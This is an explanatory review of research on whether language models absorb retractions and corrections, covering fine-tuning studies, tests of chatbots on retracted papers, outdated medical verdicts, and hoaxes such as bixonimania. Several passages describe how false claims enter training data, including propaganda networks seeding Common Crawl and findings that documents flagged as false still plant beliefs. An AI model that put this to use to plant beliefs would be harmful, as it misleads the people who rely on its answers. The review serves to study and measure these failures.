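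In *Negation Neglect* (May 2026), Mayne, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that presented a claim and flagged it as false. The models came to treat the claim as true. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents repeated the denial many times or came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Adding a specific correction, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, only partly worked. The models still showed the false belief 39.9% of the time on average across six claims.

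The wording of a warning may matter, though the evidence is thin. *gabeorosan's shortform*, an informal follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong, reported that a plain statement that the document was false mostly had little effect on what models believed. Belief fell significantly when a credible expert rejected the claim or when the text was attributed to a known fiction author. The post suggests that models respond better to forms of doubt that are common in ordinary writing.

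A retraction notice that restates the finding and then withdraws it could therefore reinforce the finding. For example, "The article reported that velorin halves the length of migraines; the journal has retracted it" contains the complete claim and no alternative. A notice would probably work better if it gave the replacement result in a full sentence, such as "a reanalysis found that velorin has no effect on migraines". But journals often can't honestly write that sentence, because many retractions don't disprove the claim.

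Real retraction notices might work better or worse than these warnings. Full training includes retraction banners on thousands of different papers, along with articles explaining what retraction means, so a model has more chances to learn how to treat the text that follows a notice. But it also includes many copies of the same papers without a banner, which Slocum and colleagues' models were not trained on.

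Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Li, Slocum, Mayne and their colleagues all fine-tuned models that were already trained, mostly on invented claims, and the studies that trained models from scratch used maths problems or ordinary Wikipedia facts. A direct test would train two models on corpora that were identical except that only one included the retraction notices for a set of real papers, then ask both models about the papers' findings.

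### The old answer can survive an update

Even when a correction changes a model's answer, the model may still accept the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. They then tested whether each model could supply the answer ("What is the cure for this disease?") and how it judged a given one ("Is this the cure?").

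The models learned to judge an answer before they could supply it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply answers collapsed, while their ability to judge answers declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

The team then rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. When the models had to supply an answer, they now gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when the team asked whether the old answer was correct, the models still answered yes, as they did for the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training data, which contained no sentence saying that the old answer was wrong.

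In the velorin example, a model might therefore give an up-to-date answer to "What shortens migraines?" but still say yes to "Is it true that velorin shortens migraines?" Someone checking a false claim they have heard is likely to ask the second kind of question. A training text that explicitly rejected the old answer might prevent this, but Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that a bare denial could fail.

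The conditions for the update were also unusually good, because every relevant sentence after the switch gave the new answer. After a real retraction, most later texts continue to give the old one, so a model would probably supply the corrected answer less reliably.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from that week's top ten. The difference was largest for the weeks just before and after, and faded by five weeks.

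The team reads this as a trace of the same multi-verse state, but the models may just have been vague about dates. Gemini 3 Flash made this kind of error about equally often for earlier and later weeks, which fits vagueness better than the survival of an old answer. GPT-5.4 made it more often for earlier weeks, as expected if old answers survived. In related tests on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, more reasoning before the answer didn't meaningfully improve overall accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

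## Can models tell that a paper has been retracted?

Most of the training experiments used invented facts, which let the researchers control each model's training data. Tests on real retracted papers lack that control, but they cover models that people use. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, led two of the main tests. Both used heavily publicised papers, to give the best chance that the models' training data mentioned the retractions.

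### Tests that did not mention retraction

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) covers 217 papers that had drawn a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. In September 2024 the team gave each paper's title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and asked it 30 times to grade the research. They used the scale from the UK's national assessment of universities, which runs from one star to four ("world leading").

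None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. About 73% of the papers averaged at least three stars, the rating for "internationally excellent" work. The model's cutoff of 1 October 2023 explains little of these results, because only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after that date.

The team also accidentally submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, close to the minimum, so GPT-4o mini marked papers down when the notice was in its input. It may also have marked some down from memory, since 27 of the 217 papers averaged below 2.5 stars, but it mostly gave general reasons for those scores, such as a lack of novelty.

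Grading is an indirect test, because a model could have learned of a retraction and not mentioned it because nobody asked. The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each claim was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

| GPT-4o mini's answer | Share of 610 replies |
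|---|---|
| True, or generally true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain, or more evidence needed | 6.2% |
| Not true or not established | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False, or false by consensus | 1.1% |

Two people sorted the replies and agreed only moderately, so the boundaries between categories are approximate. GPT-4o mini answered "true" all ten times for twelve claims. The clearest error concerned *Acinonyx kurteni*, supposedly the earliest known cheetah. Its only fossil is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The model's answers about well-known health controversies were more cautious. For five claims, three of them about Covid-19, every answer was doubtful or negative.

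These figures aren't error rates, because a retracted claim can be true. The team also had no comparison group of claims from sound papers. The retractions made no difference to GPT-4o mini's answers if it accepts two thirds of all plausible research claims, but they made a considerable difference if it accepts 90% of sound ones.

Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), the answers referenced retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. With so few papers, one or two different answers would noticeably change these proportions.

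A larger test by some of the same researchers found more warnings. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o noted the retraction about half the time and Grok 3 about a third of the time. DeepSeek-V3 never did, and it made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three called any of 20 valid papers retracted. But ChatGPT supplied links in some of its answers, so it may have searched the web, and its warnings may be weak evidence of what GPT-4o had learned in training.

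### Asking the question directly

For the 2026 study, Thelwall took the 161 papers from the earlier collection that journals had retracted before October 2023. Thelwall gave each title and abstract to three open-weight models running offline and asked for a yes or no on whether the article had been retracted, then for the reason and a copy of the notice. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

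The comparison group was 34,070 valid papers from eight journals published by MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and about 48,800 correct denials, a false-claim rate of 0.06%. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims, a rate of 0.11%, though nearly half of the full-text replies contained no answer or ignored the requested format.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.06%, most of the papers a model flags as retracted can be valid, because retracted papers are rare. Suppose 20 papers in a collection of 10,000 are retracted. A model that recognises 16% of them would correctly flag about three papers and wrongly flag about six. The share of wrong flags would probably be higher in practice, since most retracted papers are much less famous than the 161 in the test.

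Even when a model correctly labelled a paper as retracted, its explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma 3 correctly labelled the superconductivity paper as retracted but attributed the retraction to data fabrication, which is not the reason given in the journal's notice. For one valid mathematics paper, a model generated an entirely false retraction notice, which named the wrong journal and stated that the paper copied text, equations and figures from earlier work.

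Thelwall also tested whether real mistakes in the papers might explain the false alarms, by asking the models whether the MDPI papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. The answer was yes for between 58% and almost 100% of the papers, depending on the model and journal. Because the models reported errors in most papers but retractions in almost none, the false alarms were probably not based on perceived errors.

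### Why three models recognised the same papers

If the models had recognised retractions independently of each other, they would rarely have agreed. The expected number of papers that all three recognise would be

161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161) ≈ 0.5.

The actual number was 14.

| Models that reported a retraction | Papers observed | Papers expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 0.5 |
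| Two | 9 | 9.3 |
| One | 13 | 52.9 |
| None | 125 | 98.3 |

Thelwall concludes that the answers reflect something the models learned in training, probably from overlapping data. This is plausible, because developers often draw on the same web archives, and a retraction that made international news will be in most of them. The overlap also means that asking several models helps little. Between them, the three models recognised 36 of the papers (22%), only seven more than GPT OSS did alone.

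Some of the agreement could also come from the papers' content. Any model that has learned some physics may treat an abstract announcing superconductivity near room temperature as doubtful, whether or not its training data mentioned the retraction. The models' wrong explanations are consistent with this too. Comparison with the MDPI papers can't rule it out, because those were ordinary articles from eight journals. A better comparison would use unretracted papers with equally startling claims.

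### One notorious author and 21 chatbots

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthesiology researcher, has more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Konradin Metze and colleagues in Brazil used his papers in a test that resembles what a busy author might do. In April 2025 they gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, explained that it came from an old database and that they feared some of the papers "could have been retracted", and asked which ones had been. Reis, Fago and colleagues (2025) summarise the team's results in *Informações erradas, acusações falsas, linguagem ambígua*.

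| References | Number | Average share flagged as retracted | Range across chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldt's retracted papers | 50 | 42.7% | 0–94% |
| Boldt's unretracted papers | 50 | 17.8% | 0–54% |
| Papers by other authors named J. Boldt | 32 | 4.5% | 0–21.9% |

The averages combine different kinds of system. Some of the chatbots, such as Perplexity, search the web, so their answers aren't closed-book.

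Three months later the team repeated the original prompt with seven of the chatbots and also tried a shorter prompt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the answers changed, and the chatbots now described some papers as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk". Reis and colleagues report such labels from Llama 4 and Perplexity only. Metze told Retraction Watch that this hedging was useless in practice. But many of the chatbots advised the user to check PubMed or the Retraction Watch database, which would have settled the question.

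The chatbots flagged Boldt's retracted papers only 2.4 times as often as his valid ones, while Thelwall's models flagged retracted papers at least 200 times as often as valid ones. Much of this gap probably arises because Metze's references included the author's name and Thelwall's prompt did not. A model trained on accounts of Boldt's misconduct can associate his name with retraction without having learned which papers journals withdrew. The name seems to matter, since the chatbots flagged Boldt's valid papers about four times as often as those of his namesakes.

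The association can't be the whole explanation, because 4.5% is still about 80 times the false-alarm rate in Thelwall's test. Some chatbots may have confused the namesakes with Joachim Boldt, but the two tests also used different questions. Metze asked the chatbot to pick the retracted papers out of a list, in a prompt that implied there were some. Thelwall asked about one paper at a time, and "no" was a complete answer.

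Across the 21 chatbots, those that caught a larger share of the retracted papers also tended to wrongly flag a larger share of Boldt's valid papers (correlation 0.826). So a high score may mainly mean that a chatbot was more likely to flag any paper by Boldt. A chatbot that flagged all 100 of his papers would have caught every retraction without distinguishing the retracted papers from the valid ones.

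The list of valid papers may also have changed since the test. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals are still retracting Boldt's work. One anaesthesiology journal retracted eight papers in a single month, including a 2006 review that it withdrew because several key studies it cited had been retracted. Some of the papers that the chatbots wrongly identified as retracted in April 2025 could therefore be retracted later.

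### Four explanations for a missed retraction

The simplest explanation is that news of the retraction never entered the training corpus. In Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted*, Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin, puts some of the blame on journals and universities, saying that even people struggle to find out about retractions because these institutions are reluctant to mark them. Blocked crawlers and deduplication could also keep a notice out of the corpus. This may well be what happens for obscure papers, but it is less likely for papers that newspapers and Wikipedia discussed, most of which were retracted well before the models' cutoffs.

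The notice could also have been in the corpus without the model learning it. Liu and colleagues found that a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model learns it. A retraction may get too little news coverage for that, even when the original finding got enough.

A model may have learned about a retraction without connecting it to the paper's title and abstract. A news story, for example, might describe "the *Nature* superconductivity paper" and name its lead author without giving the title. In autumn 2025, Thelwall gave seven models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2021 and asked for basic details (*Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*). Even for about a thousand of that year's most cited papers, GPT-4o mini named the right journal only 32.6% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 28.2%. Reference lists name a paper's journal every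 time someone cites it, so the models had probably seen most of these papers listed with their journals hundreds of times. If they can't connect a title and abstract to a journal, they will often fail to connect them to a retraction, which far fewer texts mention.

The fourth explanation is the prompt. When the models in the 2026 study denied a retraction, they often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention one. They seem to have looked for the answer in the text they were given. Three of the MDPI papers turned out to be retracted, with "RETRACTED:" in the title, and when the models had the full text they reported this in eight of nine cases. The same problem came up in a pilot for the study of basic facts. When the prompt asked GPT-4o mini to "report" a paper's details, it often left them blank, and sometimes replied that the title and abstract didn't contain them. Changing "report"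 to "guess" fixed this.

All four explanations may be right for different papers. The evidence for a prompt effect is the most direct because it comes from the models' replies, but a model's stated reason isn't a reliable account of how it reached an answer. Gemma 3 might have replied that the abstract mentioned no retraction only because it had no other information to base an answer on.

### A test that could tell them apart

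Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed a way to separate facts a model never learned from those it learned but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. They sampled eight replies and counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable ones were right. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions without the surrounding text, two of them in reverse, such as asking for the band when the article gives the venue.

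Gemma 3 27B, which was also in Thelwall's tests, had not stored 23% of the facts. The team also found that models often failed to recall facts they had stored. So when Gemma 3 misses a retraction, it may not have stored the retraction, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it.

The same approach would work for retractions, preferably with a model whose corpus is searchable, such as Olmo 3. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026) gives an example of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model repeating an invalidated claim. A series of tests on the same papers could show why the model does this, which a single example can't.

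| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus for any text that reports the retraction | Nothing turns up | The news never entered the corpus |
| Give the model the start of such a text and let it continue | It can't supply the next detail | The model didn't learn it |
| Identify the paper by author, journal and year, then by title and abstract | It recognises the retraction only from the author, journal and year | The model didn't connect it to the title and abstract |
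| Keep the title and abstract, but ask the model to answer from memory | It recognises the retraction only with the new wording | The original prompt led it to inspect the text |

The missing detail in the second test must be hard to guess. Anyone can predict the word "retracted" after reading about fabricated data and an angry editor, so the text should stop before a detail such as the month of the retraction. Each test would also need valid papers for comparison, including some by authors with other retractions. Without them, a higher score could reflect only the author's reputation, as in the Boldt test, or extra guesses prompted by an instruction to answer from memory.

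Nobody appears to have run such a series. The existing studies changed several things at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the author's name or the wording.

### What newer models might do

Thelwall said in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that the team could run a similar study with more powerful models. No closed-book test of the leading models of December 2026 seems to have appeared since. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* comes closest, but some of the nine free tools it tested search the literature. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly.

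Related tests suggest that newer models would do better on famous papers. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested. The models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered immediately, and 11% or 12% when they reasoned first. Reasoning might therefore help a model recognise retractions that it misses in a quick reply.

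The improvement may not extend to ordinary papers. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited. But when it answered immediately, it recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85% from the most visited. Most retraction notices are probably less well represented in training data than even a little-visited Wikipedia page.

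Thelwall's test of basic facts found a similar divide between famous and obscure papers. GPT-4o mini named the right journal for 32.6% of the highly cited papers, and GPT-4.1, a larger and newer model, did so for 56.8%. For papers that nobody had cited, the score rose only from 2.7% to 6.4%.

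## Do false claims fade from answers in newer models?

Newer models might repeat corrected falsehoods less often because they train on newer text. A correction from 2021, for example, has had more time to spread when developers collect data for a 2025 model than for a 2022 one. Hardly anyone has tested this, and no published study seems to give a half-life, the time it takes for the share of answers repeating a corrected claim to fall by half.

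### What a measurement would need

To estimate a half-life, researchers would have to ask successive models the same question in the same words, with web search switched off. They would also need the date of the correction and each model's cutoff. If the share of answers that repeat the claim falls from s₀ to s₁ between two models whose cutoffs are t months apart, and the decline is steady, the half-life is

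h = t × ln 2 / ln(s₀ / s₁).

A fall from 40% to 30% in the share of responses giving the old answer over 18 months implies a half-life of about 43 months. But some of those responses may be guesses. If guessing alone would produce the old answer 20% of the time, the share above that level falls from 20 points to 10, and the half-life is 18 months.

An outdated answer can also have causes other than a missed correction. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sort wrong answers by comparing them with a dated list of everyone who has held a post. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B took over until 2023, and C has coached it since. If a model with a 2022 cutoff names B in 2026, its answer was right at its cutoff. If it names A, it has missed a change that its training data could have contained. If it names someone who never coached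 the team, it has probably made the answer up. A study of decay should count only answers that name A.

Commercial models often don't stay available long enough for such a series. During the 13-month fairness audit that *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes, providers retired two of the models, removed another and changed a fourth without changing its name. Open-weight models are easier to study because old copies still run years later.

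A falsehood may also still affect a model that answers direct questions correctly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained a model on false claims about capital cities and then on truthful corrections. The model again gave the right capitals when asked directly, but it still performed close to chance in a game that relied on the same facts. The study ran this correction test on only one model.

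### 512 medical verdicts that changed

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews clinical evidence, updates many of its reviews and sometimes changes their conclusions. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 to find 512 questions on which a later review reached a different verdict from an earlier one. For example, a 2011 review called for better trials of long-term antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2019 update concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

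The team put the 512 questions to eight models without search and asked them to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 13B to 40.6% for DeepSeek V3. For GPT-4o, the only closed commercial model tested, it was 39.4%. The models came out between August 2023 and January 2025, and the share shows no clear trend over that period. It was 37.3% for the oldest, PMC-LLaMA 13B, and 38.7% for the newest, Mistral 24B.

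Guessing could produce these percentages, even though they look alarming. The old and new verdicts always differ, so a random choice among three labels matches the old one a third of the time. The team also reports how often each label occurs, so readers can calculate the score of a program that gives the same answer to every question.

| Answer to all 512 questions | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
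|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| "Refuted" | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| "Not enough information" | 46.3% | 31.3% |
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A program that always answered "not enough information" would score as more outdated than any of the eight models, so a model could look out of date just because it was cautious.

Vladika and colleagues also compared how closely each model's answers matched the old and new verdicts, using a score that gives the three labels equal weight. Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better, though for most of them the difference was under three points. Llama 3.3 70B matched the new verdicts better by 7.4 points. Nearly all the scores were close to what random guessing would produce, so this is weak evidence.

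The models' explanations are more suggestive. The team read many of them and found that when a model gave the wrong verdict, it had most often relied on outdated references. Many of the Cochrane reviews the models cited were a decade old. Models also make up references, so a citation doesn't prove that the model learned the verdict from that review. But at least some of these answers probably came from memory.

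A likely reason is that older reviews have had longer to spread. The team searched for every review's title in Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models, and found that the average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. This fits the general finding that models learn frequently repeated facts best. But the counts don't show which verdict each text gave. Cochrane also often keeps a review's title when it updates the review, so some counts may mix old and new versions.

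All 512 claims were superseded, and the most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict. A model that still calls the evidence insufficient is out of date rather than repeating a falsehood. The results therefore can't show how long models would keep repeating claims from a falsified trial or a hoax.

### Three OpenAI models on the same questions

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing model generations in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They matched successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The two wrong answers help measure guessing, because a model that guesses should pick each of them about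 as often as the outdated recommendation.

In the main test, 14 models answered without search, including four from OpenAI. Excluding GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, leaves three commercial OpenAI models, in order of release: GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

| Answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current recommendation | 45.0% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
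| Outdated recommendation | 7.6% | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| Either of the two wrong answers | 1.7% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| "I don't know" | 36.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| No valid answer | 9.1% | 9.0% | 8.9% |

The share of outdated answers doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, mainly because GPT-4.1 never answered "I don't know". Among answers that gave either the current or the outdated recommendation, the outdated share was 14% for GPT-4o, 19% for GPT-4.1 and 18% for GPT-5. Even these figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o may have declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong. The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is small enough to be due to chance.

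Guessing explains little of this. GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation about ten times as often as the average wrong answer, so it had probably learned many of the old recommendations. Guessing probably contributed more for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, which chose the outdated recommendation 25.3% of the time and one of the two wrong answers 14.0% of the time.

Some of the outdated answers were unavoidable because the newest guidelines in the set date from 2026, after the training cutoffs of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The questions also gave the year of the guideline, which may have helped, since Hossain and colleagues found that a date makes a model more likely to give the newer of two answers. A patient who doesn't mention a year might get outdated advice more often.

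Guan and colleagues also grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that established guidelines appear more often in training data than new ones. If so, a correction might take years to reach its full effect, even if it came out well before the cutoff. But the questions differ from year to year, and those about recent guidelines may be harder.

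Another test by Guan and colleagues suggests that old recommendations do fade from answers. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, GPT-5 was right only 38% of the time, compared with 80% for current guidelines (both figures exclude replies with no usable answer). They suggest that training may make models forget historical knowledge. In these cases, GPT-5 seems to default to the newer recommendation even when the question calls for the older one.

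News audits have the same problem with unanswered questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. As a share of the questions they answered, false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. The Decoder reports that rates in the 2025 audit differed widely between chatbots, with Claude repeating false claims in 10% of cases and Perplexity in nearly 47%. Some of these chatbots search the web, so we can't infer from the trend what their models had learned.

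Other tests compare old and new claims in a single model. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024, but only 49% of claims from 2025. Since GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, this difference measures the effect of the cutoff, not whether falsehoods corrected before then had faded.

### A nonsense phrase in several generations of models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two separate accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s read across two columns of text and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase later appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation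 error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

The researchers tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original papers and checking whether each model continued with that phrase or with something sensible.

| Model | First released | Completed the passage with the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No |
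| GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Yes |

They compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. They could do this because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, and larger models tend to learn rarer phrases. The data may therefore explain only part of the difference.

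The error therefore lasted at least four years, from GPT-3 to the models of 2024. But this is weak evidence of how quickly a correction works, because these models had hardly any correction to learn. The phrase attracted wide attention only in early 2025, after they had all come out. The test also measures whether a model completes a passage with the phrase, and a model that does so could still reply that no such technique exists when someone asks about it.

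No later test of the phrase seems to have appeared. Repeating the test would be useful because articles about the error are now probably more common on the web than the error itself. Those articles also contain the phrase, so a newer model might identify it as nonsense yet still complete the old passage with it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a developer who filtered out every page containing the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

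### A disease invented in 2024

Bixonimania has much clearer dates. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented the condition, in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They published the first blog post about it on 16 March 2024 and posted two preprints, dated 26 April and 6 May. The preprints contained obvious warnings, including the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and acknowledgements thanking colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

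By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities before bixonimania.

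The chatbots almost certainly found the posts through web search rather than in their training data. The April answers came within weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. GPT-4o, which came out that May, had a cutoff of October 2023. News reports present the experiment as a story about training data. Osmanovic Thunström designed it around Common Crawl, but also mentions live web access as one way for false information to get in.

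Answers from 2025 are harder to classify because some models could have trained on the blog posts and preprints by then, but the chatbots could also look them up. None of the published accounts seems to report a test with search switched off.

*Nature* exposed the experiment on 7 April 2026, and the preprint server has since taken down both papers. Several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. Web search could explain this too, since a search for the word now finds news stories and a Wikipedia article about the hoax. A model that searches the web can give the right answer even if it learned the wrong one in training.

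A closed-book test could separate the two, using open-weight models with different cutoffs.

| Reported cutoff | What the training data could contain | What the answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Nothing about bixonimania | How often a model invents a description of an unknown disease |
| Mid-2024 to March 2026 | The posts, the preprints and papers that cite them | Whether the hoax entered the model through training |
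| Late 2026 | The same texts, plus reports of the hoax | Whether the publicity displaced it |

The models with the earliest cutoffs are useful as a comparison because a chatbot may treat any plausible-sounding disease as real. GPT-6 Astra's reported cutoff is about three weeks after the *Nature* article, so its training data may contain little of the coverage. The full effect of that coverage may not be measurable until later models come out.

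### How errors return to the web

A false claim may outlive its source if people or models repeat it in new documents. A paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited one of the bixonimania preprints and called the disease an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, but anyone who had copied its description of bixonimania would have to correct their copy separately.

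Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in scientific papers, suspects that language models learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from the digitised papers and then inserted it into new papers that researchers wrote with the models' help. By April 2025 the phrase appeared in 22 papers, and it had become more common in the 2020s, which fits this explanation. But the Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 came before GPT-3, so models can't have caused every case. Nobody has shown how many of the later authors used a model.

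The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. An audit in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found some of the network's pages in Common Crawl, and signs that language models had learned from the material.

*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested part of this loop in a simulation. Four models (Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1) wrote short articles about 12 facts over five rounds. Their source material included a false version of each fact more often than the correct one. From the third round, Liu split the simulation into two versions. In one, the models also received the articles from the previous round, and in the other they received outside material of the same length instead.

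| Final-round articles, out of 96 | Outside material only | Earlier articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Endorsed the false claim | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopted the correct version | 25 | 22 |

When articles were fed back as input, the false claim appeared more often but fewer articles endorsed it. The writers tended to present it as something other people believed. For example, one article said of a NASA briefing held in Washington that "most community posts place the event in Houston".

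With recycling, seven more articles contained the complete false claim, six of them from Kimi. Even without recycling, 85 of 96 articles contained the claim, mainly because the source material was heavily weighted towards it.

Liu then edited the false detail out of some earlier articles before passing them on. This made almost no difference for the 12 facts, because the writers could still find the detail in their other sources. After Liu removed Houston from the earlier NASA article, it reappeared in a new article. The same could happen to a publisher that corrects its own page while copies remain elsewhere.

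This simulation shows how false claims survive in text, not how they enter a model, because its models did not train on the articles. But a crawler could collect such articles for the next training corpus. Their cautious wording might not help much, since Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn a claim even from documents that flag it as false. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Freethink that he expects the problem to grow as future datasets include more model-written text.

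### Does publicity matter more than formal correction?

Current models usually reject many well-known falsehoods. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports an audit of four frontier models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of 2,268 responses, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether the claim was true in the other 16%.

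The models rejected 93% of fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of those that none had debunked. Exploratory analyses suggest that the models learned from the fact-checks during training. Most of these falsehoods had no publisher willing to retract them, so the models must have relied on other people's reporting or on how implausible the claims were.

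The 17-point difference may overstate the effect of the fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading widely, and newspapers may debunk the same claims independently. Some fabrications are also easier to disprove than others. The 76% rejection rate shows that models could dismiss most fabrications without a certified fact-check.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer to a before-and-after test. From February 2026 it asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before it published its fact-checks, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window gave the right answer after publication, and some other corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. But on at least five claims, a model repeated its mistake. OpenAI and Google objected that Full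 Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps, and Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date.

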